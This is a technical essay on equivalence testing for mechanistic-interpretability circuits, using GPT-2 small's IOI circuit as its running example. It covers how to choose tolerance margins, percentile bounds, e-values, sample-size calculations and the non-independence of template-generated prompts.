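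The worst IOI prompts look ordinary. The largest divergence was on "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model predicted "Tiffany", but with one particular donor the circuit's top prediction was "them". Romantic objects stood out, since six of the ten worst combinations involved a kiss or a necklace. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the six pair the same sentence about Erica with different donors, and the other four of the ten involve a basketball. Better evidence comes from a breakdown of all one million combinations, in which the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces, though it also did poorly on some other objects.

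uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects may activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The later experiments by Zhang and colleagues support the broader idea that the object influences the choice of name. They took the 137 mistakes that their enlarged circuit had newly reproduced and replaced the information it received about the object with information about a snack. This restored the right name on 107 of them. They did not establish which property of the object was responsible.

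The maximum in a sample is a poor basis for an equivalence claim. It shows that the true worst case is at least that bad, but an unseen prompt could always be worse. A high percentile is different, because a sample can put an upper bound on it. To bound the 95th percentile, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sort the sampled divergences and take a value slightly further up the list, such as the 96th percentile of the sample. The bound is valid unless too many of the sampled values happen to fall below the true 95th percentile, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. They calculated how many independent samples are necessary:

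| Percentile to bound | Sample percentile used | Confidence | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 99th | 95% | 59 |
| 95th | 96th | 95% | 1,282 |
| 95th | 96th | 99% | 2,437 |
| 99th | 99.5th | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99th | 99.5th | 99% | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 99.95th | 99.9% | 31,236 |

The first row is another form of the rule of three. With 59 samples, the sample's 99th percentile is its largest value, and the probability that all 59 fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The first row needs far fewer samples than the second, but the largest value may be well above the percentile it bounds, so a good circuit is less likely to pass.

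Each prompt and each donor appears 1,000 times in the one million combinations, so the combinations are not independent samples. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso treat them as 1,000 samples, a number they consider an underestimate. On that basis, they are about 93% confident that the 99.5th percentile of their data is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile.

An upper bound on the 99th percentile of the divergence becomes an equivalence test once a researcher chooses a margin δ. The null hypothesis is that the 99th percentile is at least δ, and the circuit passes if the upper bound is below δ. This is the same as showing that the divergence reaches δ on fewer than 1% of prompts, so the binomial test for disagreements works here too. Passing supports a much stronger claim than a small average does, but it still allows failures of any size on the remaining 1%.

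### MIB's circuit–model distance

The MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues measures how close circuits come to the full model but does not test for equivalence. Its *circuit–model distance* (CMD) is a score for a circuit-finding method, which produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. For each size, researchers compute the normalised faithfulness f and its distance from 1, |1 − f|. The CMD is the area under the curve of these distances. On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits score 0.75 and the best method scores 0.02.

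A score of 0.02 is weak evidence about any single circuit, especially a small one. The area is computed over the proportion of edges, so the circuit with half of all edges has a weight of 0.4, while the four smallest sizes, up to 1% of edges, have a combined weight of about 0.014. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at those four sizes could still score below 0.02 if its larger circuits were perfect. A method that recovered nothing at any size smaller than the complete model would score 0.75, the same as the random circuits.

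The absolute value prevents an overshoot at one circuit size from cancelling an undershoot at another. But it is taken after averaging over prompts, so errors of +2 and −2 logits on different prompts still cancel.

To turn this score into an equivalence test, a researcher would first have to pick one circuit and a margin for |1 − f|. The null hypothesis would be that f is at least δ away from 1. As long as the model's average is above the floor (the score with everything ablated), the version of TOST for percentage margins works here too, once the floor is included:

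average of [ circuit − (1 − δ) · model − δ · floor ] > 0

average of [ circuit − (1 + δ) · model + δ · floor ] < 0

The circuit passes if the data support both inequalities at the 0.05 threshold. The margin is now a fraction of the distance between the floor and the model.

The test would also have to account for sampling error, which can be large. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated this error by keeping the circuit and task fixed and repeatedly drawing pairs of resamples from test sets of 200 prompts. For the median task variant, 95% of pairs differed in faithfulness by at most 5.6 percentage points. A measured faithfulness of 0.97 on 200 prompts could therefore come from a circuit whose true value is 0.93.

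Normalised faithfulness is also less reliable outside simple, carefully constructed tasks. *Query Circuits* (2025) found it unstable for circuits that explain a model's answers to individual questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and proposed a different measure. The two inequalities above avoid the division but still average over prompts, so a claim about individual prompts would need a per-prompt distance such as |d|.

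## Setting the tolerance margin

A claim that a circuit is equivalent to its model means little until the researcher states the margin, δ. Almost any circuit is equivalent if δ is wide enough, though a δ of zero requires a perfect match. Researchers have to choose δ by scientific judgement, because no test can determine how far a circuit can be from the model and still stand in for it. Koobs and Koning (2026) explain in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that the test limits the risk of falsely declaring equivalence only relative to the chosen margin, so a researcher who wants that guarantee has to commit to a number that may be hard to defend.

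### What the circuit is for

A margin is easiest to defend when it comes from a planned use of the circuit. Suppose a researcher wants to use the IOI circuit to estimate how confident GPT-2 small is in the right name. Each extra logit of difference between the right name and the wrong one multiplies the odds of the right name over the wrong one by about 2.7. At the model's average logit difference of 3.56, the odds are about 35 to 1.

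| Margin | Range of odds | Probability of the right name, counting only the two names |
|---|---|---|
| 0.356 logits (10%) | 25 to 1 up to 50 to 1 | 96.1% to 98.0% |
| 0.712 logits (20%) | 17 to 1 up to 72 to 1 | 94.5% to 98.6% |

Either margin could be acceptable to someone who only needs to know that the model gives its answer a probability of about 97%, but probably not to someone studying a single attention head. If removing the head lowers the model's score by 0.3 logits, the margin should be well below 0.3 logits, because otherwise the mismatch between circuit and model could be larger than the head's effect. For predicting the model's mistakes, a margin on how often the circuit and model disagree is more useful than one on the average score.

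### A share of the model's score

Researchers who have no particular use in mind usually fall back on a percentage. But a percentage needs a base, and circuit papers use at least two: the full model's score, and the gap between that score and a floor with everything ablated. The margin in logits is

margin = share × (model − floor)

where the floor is zero if the researcher simply divides by the model's score. The table shows what "10%" means for a model that scores 3.56.

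| Base for the 10% | Size of the base | Margin in logits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's score | 3.56 | 0.356 |
| Gap to a floor of −3.56 (donor prompts with the names swapped) | 7.12 | 0.712 |
| Gap to a floor of +1.56 (invented: the ablated network still favors the right name) | 2.00 | 0.200 |

Whether a circuit passes can depend on the base used to calculate a percentage margin. In the worked TOST example, the IOI circuit failed with a margin of 0.356 logits and passed with one of 0.712. With the same measured gap, it would therefore fail at a 10% margin in a paper that divides by the model's score but pass at 10% in a paper that uses the swapped-name floor.

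The swapped-name floor gives generous scores because it starts from a network that favors the wrong name. A circuit that has no preference between the names on average, and so has an average score of zero, would already get a normalised faithfulness of 50%. This scoring is suitable for measuring how much of the effect of swapping the names a circuit undoes, but less suitable for measuring how closely the circuit reproduces the model's preference. Whichever base researchers choose, they should also state the margin in logits.

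The floor also limits how wide the margin can be. In non-inferiority trials of drugs, the margin has to be smaller than the old treatment's advantage over a placebo, or a useless drug could pass. An empty circuit corresponds to the placebo, and a random circuit of the same size is usually harder to beat. If random circuits with the same number of edges fall short of the model by 0.6 logits on average, a margin of 0.712 would accept a typical random circuit.

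A margin can also be judged by comparing it with a known large effect. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Making two action heads agree*, studied robot controllers in which two branches of a network can choose different routes around an obstacle. They proved that sharing one kind of random input should not affect whether the branches agree, and confirmed this to within a margin of ±2% set in advance. Sharing a different kind of input had an effect that varied by 90.3 percentage points depending on the set-up, so the 2% margin is small by comparison.

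### Noise between repeated measurements

It seems pointless to require a closer match than the system has with itself when retrained. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compared five routing designs for language models that send each token to a few small subnetworks, called experts. Retraining one design with a different random seed changed its loss, a measure of prediction error, by 0.013. The largest difference between two designs was 0.023, or 1.8 times as much.

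All ten pairs of designs passed at the paper's margin of 0.03. Seed noise alone cannot justify that margin, since the most different pair would have failed at 0.013. The designs' average perplexities (another scale for prediction error) also spanned 0.60, five times the typical standard deviation between seeds. That ratio suggests that the differences are real, though perhaps too small to matter, whereas the paper describes the effects of routing as modest relative to seed variance. The case for equivalence therefore needs a reason to regard 0.03 as negligible.

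This justification is weaker for circuits because the model is fixed and only the measurement varies. If changing the donor prompts shifts the circuit's average score by 0.1 logits, a margin of 0.02 makes sense only for a claim that specifies the donor prompts.

Sampling error is a poor basis for a margin, because using four times as many prompts would roughly halve the error without changing the circuit.

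### Deriving the margin from power

Liu and Gandy nevertheless propose a margin that depends on sampling error, as part of their kernel tests for whole distributions. The researcher chooses a small distance θ′ and asks for, say, 80% power whenever the true distance is no greater than that. The margin is then

θ = θ′ + γ(0.95) + γ(0.80)

Here the sampling error is below γ(0.95) in 95% of samples and below γ(0.80) in 80% of them. The γ(0.95) term keeps the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence at 5%, and the γ(0.80) term gives the test 80% power. In the paper's simulations, tests using this rule had at least the intended power. In one set of tests the power was close to 100% instead of 80%, so the margin was wider than necessary.

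The objection is that poor data lead to a looser standard. Applying the same idea to the average of d, with θ′ = 0 and a known standard deviation of 1.0 logit, gives a margin of 2.93 standard errors.

| Prompts | Derived margin in logits | Share of the model's score | Chance that a circuit with a true gap of 0.46 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 41% | 63% |
| 16 | 0.73 | 21% | 29% |
| 100 | 0.29 | 8% | under 0.1% |
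| 400 | 0.15 | 4% | under 0.1% |

A researcher who wants this circuit to pass should therefore use very few prompts, which is the incentive that equivalence tests were supposed to remove. The algebra shows why it has returned. Liu and Gandy's bootstrap test concludes equivalence if

observed distance + γ(0.95) < θ

Substituting the derived margin cancels γ(0.95) and leaves

observed distance < θ′ + γ(0.80)

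Under this rule, a circuit passes if a tolerant difference test of θ′ is not significant at a threshold of 0.20. When θ′ is zero, the test becomes an ordinary difference test. The risk of false equivalence relative to θ is still limited to 5%, but θ now depends on the amount of data.

The formula is more useful for planning. A researcher can set a margin on other grounds, then collect enough prompts for the derived margin to fall below it. Liu and Gandy connect their proposal to the "small telescopes" approach in psychology, which bases the margin on the sample size of the original study, so replicators cannot loosen the standard by collecting less data.

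### The convention for generic drugs

A fixed convention keeps the person claiming equivalence from choosing the margin. The best-known example is the rule for generic drugs. Researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood and how high its concentration peaks, then divide the generic's average by the original's. The 90% confidence interval for each ratio has to lie between 80% and 125%.

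The limits of 80% and 125% are symmetric as ratios, although they are not equally far from 100%. If the generic delivers 80% as much as the original, the original delivers 125% as much as the generic, so the verdict doesn't depend on which product is the numerator. On a natural-log scale the limits are −0.223 and +0.223, and the test is an ordinary TOST.

The margin rests on a general medical judgement that, for most drugs, differences in exposure of less than about 20% do not matter to patients. A generic still cannot routinely deliver 20% less, because the whole confidence interval has to fall within the limits. With a standard error of 0.05 on the logarithmic scale, the observed ratio has to lie between roughly 87% and 115%.

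The judgement does not hold for every drug, so European regulators narrow the limits to about 90–111% when a small change in exposure can do harm. Regulators also allow wider limits for some drugs whose absorption varies a lot between doses in the same patient. This wider margin is based on noise, but the noise is variation in the original drug's absorption, which a larger trial measures more precisely but does not reduce.

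Under the 80–125% rule, the circuit in the worked IOI example would count as equivalent, because its 90% interval runs from 82% to 92% of the model's score, treating the model's average as fixed. With the larger gap that Conmy and colleagues measured, the circuit would fail, since its average is 79% of the model's. But there is little reason to trust either result. Pharmacologists have long experience of how exposure relates to benefit and harm, while nobody has comparable evidence about what goes wrong when a circuit is 20% off. Ratios are also poorly suited to logit differences, which can be zero or negative.

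A conventional margin for circuits could still be useful because it would make papers comparable and stop researchers from choosing whatever margin their own circuit can meet. The convention would need to specify the score, the ablation and the base for any percentage, and it should allow a tighter margin for demanding uses.

### Tolerances that circuit researchers already use

Researchers already use tolerances when they decide how large a circuit should be. Some take the smallest circuit whose mean unfaithfulness falls below 0.2, and others prune the network until its loss on the task reaches a target. Hanna and colleagues aim to recover at least 85% of the model's performance, which amounts to a one-sided margin of 15%.

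These cut-offs differ from equivalence margins because researchers usually compare them with a sample average and make no allowance for chance. A circuit whose true unfaithfulness is exactly 0.2 has about an even chance of scoring below the cut-off, whereas an equivalence test would pass it no more than 5% of the time. Trying many circuit sizes and stopping at the first one that passes makes a lucky result even more likely.

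Another problem with a target loss is that it may not depend on the full model's loss. If the target is 0.15, a circuit that just meets it is 0.01 worse than a model with a loss of 0.14, but 0.10 worse than a model with a loss of 0.05. The target is a standard for doing the task, so a researcher who wants to claim a match has to convert it into a gap from the full model's loss.

Some tolerances apply to each step of a search instead of the finished circuit. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC removes an edge if doing so increases the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold. These increases can add up. With a threshold of 0.001 and 30,000 removed edges, the rule alone would allow a total increase of up to 30, so the finished circuit needs a separate margin.

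In a June 2026 position paper, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues call for shared guidelines that would let outsiders check interpretability claims. One of their example criteria for circuits requires that routing the computation through the circuit preserve the model's behaviour "within a small, predefined tolerance". Another allows the removal of unnecessary components as long as performance falls by no more than a preset amount. They also want researchers to report their thresholds, ablation settings, data and code, so that an auditor can recompute the results.

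The guideline does not attach a number to "small" and avoids exact thresholds that would not suit every case. This is reasonable in a field with so many tasks and scores. But one of its goals is to make claims comparable across labs, and two labs that predefine tolerances of 5% and 30% could both say that they met the criterion. The guideline would be more useful if researchers were also expected to give the reason for their number. The requirement that the tolerance be predefined is easier to enforce than the requirement that it be small, since a dated record can show when a researcher chose it.

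### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

When the margin is set matters because a modest change in it can change the result. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, asked 47 people to rate the answers of ten language models against expert references. Eight of the models scored within 2.9 percentage points of each other. All 28 pairs among those eight were equivalent at the 5-point margin the researchers had specified in advance, but only 24 were equivalent at 3 points. The four pairs that failed involved models at the extremes of the group, such as Llama and Qwen.

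The researchers set the margin at 5 points in advance, so the result at 3 points is a useful check on how robust the conclusion is. Passing would have been much weaker evidence if they had chosen 5 points after seeing the 2.9-point spread. The rating scale runs from 1 to 5 and covers 100 percentage points, so 5 points is a fifth of one rating step.

The study of routing designs used a margin of 0.03, and only a narrow range of margins would have supported its conclusions. At a margin of 0.02, the two most different designs would have failed the equivalence test, because their observed gap was 0.023. Ternovtsii and Bilak also included a control that they expected to fail, a standard router with over five times as many routing parameters. Its loss was 0.033 lower than that of the best of the five designs. At a margin of 0.05, the control would probably have passed too, and the study could not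 have concluded that the size of the router matters more than its design. The margin of 0.03 corresponds to about one point of perplexity, a round number that researchers might well choose in advance, but the result is confirmatory only if Ternovtsii and Bilak did so.

The control is worth copying in circuit research. Before testing a circuit, a researcher could run the same test on a random circuit of the same size, or on the circuit with one important head removed. If the control circuit also passes, the margin is too wide to support an interesting claim.

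### Exclusion bounds and equivalence verdicts

A researcher who has no margin can report the smallest one that the data support. For TOST at the 0.05 threshold, this is

smallest margin = |d̄| + t*·SE

which is the distance from zero to the far end of the 90% interval. For the worked IOI example it is 0.46 + 0.17, or 0.63 logits. The result is an *exclusion bound*, since it rules out average gaps of 0.63 logits or more. An equivalence verdict requires a further step, which is to compare the bound with a standard for what counts as negligible.

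*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports bounds of this kind. In the study, a newer version replaced a language model that scores research proposals, and Zhang and Yang tested whether the old and new versions would agree more closely if both received the same facts about each proposal. The facts narrowed the gap between versions by an estimated 0.060 standard deviations, and the data excluded effects of 0.143 or more. This supports their conclusion that supplying facts does not fix the problem. It does not show that facts have a negligible effect, because two of the version changes had gaps of about 0.3 standard deviations on a reference set of proposals, and 0.143 is nearly half of that.

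The same caution applies to *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of replacing experts pruned from a language model. It calls two methods "statistically indistinguishable" on two models and adds that post-hoc bounds rule out differences beyond 0.81 and 0.73 percentage points of accuracy. Adding the bounds is much better than reporting non-significance alone. But elsewhere the paper treats a loss of about 0.8 points from a different design choice as a meaningful drop. By that standard, the data don't quite rule out a meaningful difference on the first model.

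### Margins that depend on the data

Koobs and Koning argue that the bound should replace the verdict. By their account, Westlake effectively proposed this in 1976, but other statisticians recast the problem as a test with a fixed margin, and drug regulators adopted that version. Later writers mostly treated data-dependent margins as exploratory.

Koobs and Koning base their case on what a decision-maker can do with the result. If the harm from relying on a circuit grows with its gap from the model, a decision-maker can calculate the harm at a gap of 0.63 logits and know that the procedure understates the true harm in at most 5% of studies, whatever decision they make. A test at a fixed margin gives all the necessary information only if the harm depends solely on whether the gap is above or below that margin. Koobs and Koning suspect this is rare, since people would otherwise find margins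 easier to choose.

The 5% guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the error level in advance. It fails if they look at the bounds for several levels and pick the most attractive combination. To see why, imagine that the true gap is exactly equal to some margin, and that a researcher claims equivalence at the strictest of three levels the data allow: 0.05, 0.01 or 0.001. Count each false claim as 1 divided by the level claimed, so that a mistake made with more confidence costs more. With any single level fixed in advance, the average cost is at most 1. With this strategy, the researcher wrongly claims 0.05 in 4% of studies, 0.01 in 0.9% and 0.001 in 0.1%, and the average cost is

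0.04 × 20 + 0.009 × 100 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 2.7

Koobs and Koning keep the average cost at or below 1, however the researcher chooses the level, by replacing tests with *e-values*. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Large values are therefore rare under the null, and a value of 20 or more occurs at most 5% of the time. For the average of d, with a known standard error, one version works like this:

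1. Take a candidate margin δ. The null hypothesis is that the true average gap is at least δ in either direction.
2. Calculate how likely the observed average would be if the true gap were exactly −δ, do the same for +δ, and average the two.
3. Calculate how likely the observed average would be for each gap between −δ and +δ, and average over all of them.
4. Divide the result of step 3 by the result of step 2. This is the e-value for that margin.
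5. Repeat for other margins. For any error level α, the supported margin is the smallest one with an e-value of at least 1/α.

The table applies these steps to the worked IOI example, with an average of −0.46 and a standard error of 0.10.

| Margin in logits | E-value | Error level (1 / e-value) | Ordinary TOST p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2.3 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 6.3 | 0.16 | 0.008 |
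| 0.75 | 22 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 0.80 | 101 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |

The e-value method lets a researcher read the whole table before choosing a row, but it gives a wider margin. At the 0.05 level the margin is about 0.75 logits, or 21% of the model's score, compared with 0.63 logits for a TOST bound whose level was fixed in advance.

Koobs and Koning also describe a direct counterpart of TOST, which calculates an e-value for each side and keeps the smaller one. It needs weaker assumptions and can handle a standard deviation estimated from the data, but it is less sensitive. In this example, with the standard error treated as known, it would give an e-value of 3.2 instead of 6.3 at a margin of 0.70.

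E-values are also easy to combine. If two labs test the same circuit on independent sets of prompts and each gets an e-value of 6.3 at a margin of 0.70, the product is about 40, enough to support that margin at the 0.05 level. E-values from different analyses of the same prompts are not independent, so the researcher can average them instead of multiplying.

Critics of data-dependent margins object that a claim of equivalence at such a margin is guaranteed to succeed, because the margin is set to whatever the data support. Koobs and Koning also cite the argument that an identical repeat of the experiment would support the same margin only half the time. They reply that both objections treat the bound as a test, and that it should instead be judged by the guarantee it gives decision-makers.

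That reply works for a circuit paper that only reports a bound. It does not justify calling the circuit equivalent to the full model, because e-values control how often the bound is wrong but don't determine whether 0.75 logits is small. A researcher who wants to claim equivalence still needs a justified margin, preferably written down before the circuit runs on the test prompts.

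## How many prompts an equivalence claim needs

After choosing a score and a margin, a researcher can calculate how many prompts the test needs to give a circuit a fair chance of passing. For TOST on the average of d, the number depends on the margin δ, the true average gap μ, and the standard deviation σ of d across prompts. It also depends on whether the prompts are independent, and prompts generated from templates usually are not.

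### Sample sizes for TOST

With a 0.05 threshold and 80% power, the approximate number of prompts is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · σ² / δ² = 8.56 · σ² / δ², if μ is zero

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · σ² / (δ − |μ|)² = 6.18 · σ² / (δ − |μ|)², if it is not

The 1.645 comes from the threshold, and the other number in each formula comes from the power. A circuit with no true gap can fail by appearing too low or too high, so the first formula allows a 10% chance of each. A circuit with a true gap nearly always fails on the side where the gap lies, so the second formula allows the full 20% on that side. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, gives both formulas for two separate groups of subjects. The circuit and the model run on the same prompts, so their data are paired, and *Equivalence Tests* explains that a paired study needs half as many pairs as a two-group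 study needs subjects per group.

The table keeps the assumption from the worked IOI example that σ is 1.0 logit.

| Margin in logits | Share of GPT-2 small's IOI score | Prompts if the true gap is zero | Prompts if the true gap is half the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.712 | 20% | 17 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 35 | 99 |
| 0.356 | 10% | 68 | 196 |
| 0.178 | 5% | 271 | 781 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 857 | 2,474 |

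Halving the margin or doubling σ quadruples the number of prompts needed, so it is worth estimating σ in a small pilot run. The last column is safer for planning because a true gap of exactly zero is unlikely.

The number grows without limit as the true gap approaches the margin. With δ = 0.5:

| True gap | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99 |
| 0.40 | 619 |
| 0.46 | 3,865 |
| 0.49 | 61,826 |
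| 0.50 | No number is enough |

If the true gap equals the margin, the circuit passes at most 5% of the time, however many prompts the researcher collects. The third row uses the gap that Wang and colleagues measured for the IOI circuit. With the wider 20% margin, that gap requires 98 prompts, so the 100 prompts in the worked example gave the circuit about an 80% chance of passing.

Both formulas treat σ as known, but researchers estimate it from the data. Shieh recommends an exact power calculation that accounts for this, and found that it agreed with simulations to within 0.003. The difference matters mainly in very small studies. In one of Shieh's settings, the approximation gives four subjects per group when five are necessary. For the first table above, the exact method adds only one or two prompts to each entry. The second formula also ignores the chance of failing on the far side.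 As a result, when the true gap is below about 15% of the margin, it gives fewer prompts than the first formula does for a gap of zero, which can't be right.

These numbers apply to averages. Claims about percentiles or rates of disagreement need the binomial calculations behind the rule of three.

### Reversing the published sign test

The sign test by Shi and colleagues presumes that the circuit's long-run share of wins is within 0.1 of one half. To reverse it, a researcher presumes that the share is at most 0.4 or at least 0.6, and runs two binomial tests on the number of wins, k:

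- The first p-value is the probability of k or fewer wins if the true share is 0.6.
- The second p-value is the probability of k or more wins if the true share is 0.4.

The circuit passes if both p-values are at or below 0.05. Each prompt is now a win or a loss, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the normal approximation is easy to apply. The 90% interval cannot fit between 0.4 and 0.6 until n reaches (1.645 · 0.5 / 0.1)², or about 68. For 80% power when the true share is one half, n must be 8.56 · 0.25 / 0.01, or about 214. Exact binomial calculations give a minimum slightly above 68 and again give about 214 for 80% power.

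| Prompts | Wins that establish equivalence | Chance of passing if the true share is one half |
|---|---|---|
| 75 or fewer | None | 0% |
| 76 | 38 | 9% |
| 100 | 49 to 51 | 24% |
| 150 | 71 to 79 | 54% |
| 214 | 98 to 116 | 81% |

Power sometimes falls as prompts are added. At 215 prompts it drops to about 78%, because wins are whole numbers and the passing range shrinks by one, to 99–116. Power also depends heavily on the true share of wins. If that share is 0.45 instead of 0.5, reaching 80% power takes about 600 prompts.

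With too few prompts, every circuit fails the reversed test, whereas every circuit passes the published one. Reversal corrects only the burden of proof, so the test still ignores the size of d and fails an exact copy of the model.

### Why generated prompts are not independent

Wang and colleagues' generator can produce a vast number of IOI prompts, but they all come from 15 templates. If the circuit does badly on one sentence pattern, d will be low for every prompt with that pattern, and a researcher will learn little from the hundredth such prompt after seeing the first ten. Different templates may also be very similar. For example, Wu and colleagues list 14 IOI templates, but these are seven sentences, each written with the two names in both orders.

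Prompts also share replacement activations and names drawn from a limited list. Under mean ablation, every prompt from a template may receive the same average activations. When those averages come from only about seven sentences, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, an error in them shifts d in the same direction for every prompt from that template. Reusing one donor prompt's activations for many prompts has a similar effect under resample ablation.

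Survey statisticians handle this with the *design effect*. If there are m prompts from each template, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the variance in d that lies between templates. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective number, meaning the number of independent prompts that would estimate the average equally well. If ρ is zero, the design effect is 1 and every prompt counts in full. If ρ is 1, all prompts from a template have the same d, and only the number of templates matters.

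The table shows the effect for 15 templates and an assumed ρ of 0.1.

| Prompts per template | Total prompts | Design effect | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 1.9 | 79 |
| 20 | 300 | 2.9 | 103 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 10.9 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 100.9 | 149 |

The effective number of prompts from these 15 templates can't exceed 15/ρ, or 150. If a circuit's true gap is half the 10% margin, the test needs 196 independent prompts for 80% power, so adding more prompts from the same templates would never be enough. About 29 templates with 20 prompts each would be enough.

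### Testing by template

Ignoring the templates can change the result. Suppose the average d over 300 prompts, 20 from each of 15 templates, is −0.20, with σ = 1.0 and ρ = 0.1 as before. A researcher who treats the prompts as independent gets a standard error of 0.058 and a 90% interval from −0.30 to −0.10, so the circuit passes at a margin of 0.356. The correct standard error is 0.098. With 15 templates, t* is 1.76, so the interval runs from −0.37 to −0.03 and the circuit fails. If the true gap were exactly at the margin, a researcher who ignored the templates would declare equivalence about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

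A simple remedy is to average d within each template and run TOST on the 15 averages. This requires no estimate of ρ. Another is to resample by template:

1. Draw 15 templates at random from the 15, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the prompts from each template drawn, and calculate the average of d.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the averages as the 90% interval, and check whether it lies inside the margin.

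With so few templates, this interval tends to be about 10% too narrow, so TOST on the averages is safer. Neither method accounts for names that recur across templates. If the list of names is long enough, the researcher can avoid this problem by using each name only once.

A researcher who claims only that the circuit matches the model on prompts from this generator can treat the 15 templates as fixed. Differences between them then add no sampling error, provided each has its proper share of the prompts. But most readers will take a claim about indirect object identification to cover sentences that fit none of the templates. For that broader claim, the templates are a sample, and not a random one, because researchers chose them. Testing more prompts from the same templates cannot show how the circuit behaves on a new sentence pattern.

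### How much circuits vary with the prompts

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of template matters a great deal. They took 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 small has to choose a singular or plural verb, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. They compared circuits by *overlap*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

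Wu and colleagues took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and ran it on "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 12 percentage points higher than the wrong form, but the circuit gave the wrong form a probability 22 points higher. They picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. They conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. That may be too pessimistic, since different templates could still fall into a small number of groups, as they did in this study.

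In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits change when the search runs on different data. Their main search method, EAP-IG, estimates each edge's importance from gradients, which is much faster than ablating edges one at a time. They varied the data in three ways and averaged the results over three models and up to three tasks. *Circuit error* is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

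| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| Drawing a new data set | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did, although Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of the same study as evidence that paraphrasing can yield dramatically different circuits. The rows of the table are not quite comparable, because the paraphrasing row leaves out the verb task. A resampled data set also contains only about 63% of the original prompts, with some repeated, so it is effectively smaller. And the average circuit for a whole data set can stay stable even if the circuits for individual templates differ.

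The overlap figures may also overstate the instability, because some of these circuits are tiny. For one of the models, the sizes range from 3 to 33, presumably counted in edges. Two six-edge circuits that share four edges have an overlap of only 0.5. Some of the variation also comes from the search method. Wu and colleagues developed a different way of scoring edges, and the circuits it produced overlapped at least as much across fresh samples of 1,000 prompts as those from EAP-IG.

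Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it has an average overlap of at least 0.8 across at least 100 resampled data sets. An equivalence test does not require stability, because two circuits with few edges in common could both match the model. But a test of one circuit supports a claim only about that circuit. To claim that a search method finds equivalent circuits, a researcher would have to repeat the search on fresh samples and count each search as one observation.

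### Extreme scores on single prompts

Sample-size calculations are also harder if the researcher scores each prompt with a ratio, because the ratio can be very large on some prompts. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as the distance of a prompt's normalised faithfulness from 1. On one prompt it was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges but rose to about 80 when they added more edges. They also found large values when they searched for a circuit on each prompt separately, so averaging over different prompts can't be the only cause.

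The extreme ratios arise partly because the denominator is small. They add that when the model responds weakly to a prompt, the contributions of its most important edges shrink much more than those of minor edges, which hardly change. A circuit keeps mainly the important edges, so it misses a larger share of a weak response than of a strong one. They conclude that the extreme values are largely benign, and recommend dividing the circuit's total across prompts by the model's total instead of averaging each prompt's ratio.

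This advice is sound for claims about averages. If one prompt in 100 had an unfaithfulness of 20 and the rest had none, the average would be 0.2 and the standard deviation about 2, so showing that the average is below 0.25 would take roughly 10,000 prompts. The argument for the advice is weaker when the claim is about the model's answers. When the top two answers have nearly equal logits, even a small error in those logits can change the model's answer, and dividing the totals gives such prompts very little weight.

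### Counting the wrong thing

A large data set can contain few independent observations. Shi and colleagues used an Induction data set of 40 sequences, each 300 tokens long. That is 12,000 tokens, but tokens in the same sequence share a context, so the sample size for an equivalence test is 40.

Researchers can also make the opposite choice and discard most of their observations. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied how well language models solve puzzles that require many exact steps. Across 12 models, a prompt encouraging longer reasoning raised accuracy over the comparison prompt by only 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. To show that the two prompts were equivalent within 5 points, the researchers ran each one three times on the same puzzles and applied TOST to the three pairs of average scores.

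The models ran at temperature 0, which is meant to make their output repeatable, so the runs differed only because of small irregularities in hardware and software. The spread between runs is almost no guide to how the results would vary on other puzzles. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the runs are not independent samples and call the equivalence claim suggestive. They add that a paired test on individual puzzles would have been stronger, but they had not kept the records that link each puzzle's results across conditions.

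Their conclusion is still probably right. GPT-4o scored 28.3% without encouragement and 29.1% with it. If each score came from 5,000 separate puzzles, the 90% interval for the difference would run from about −0.7 to +2.3 points, well inside the margin. The actual interval would be somewhat wider because these scores cover only the harder puzzles.

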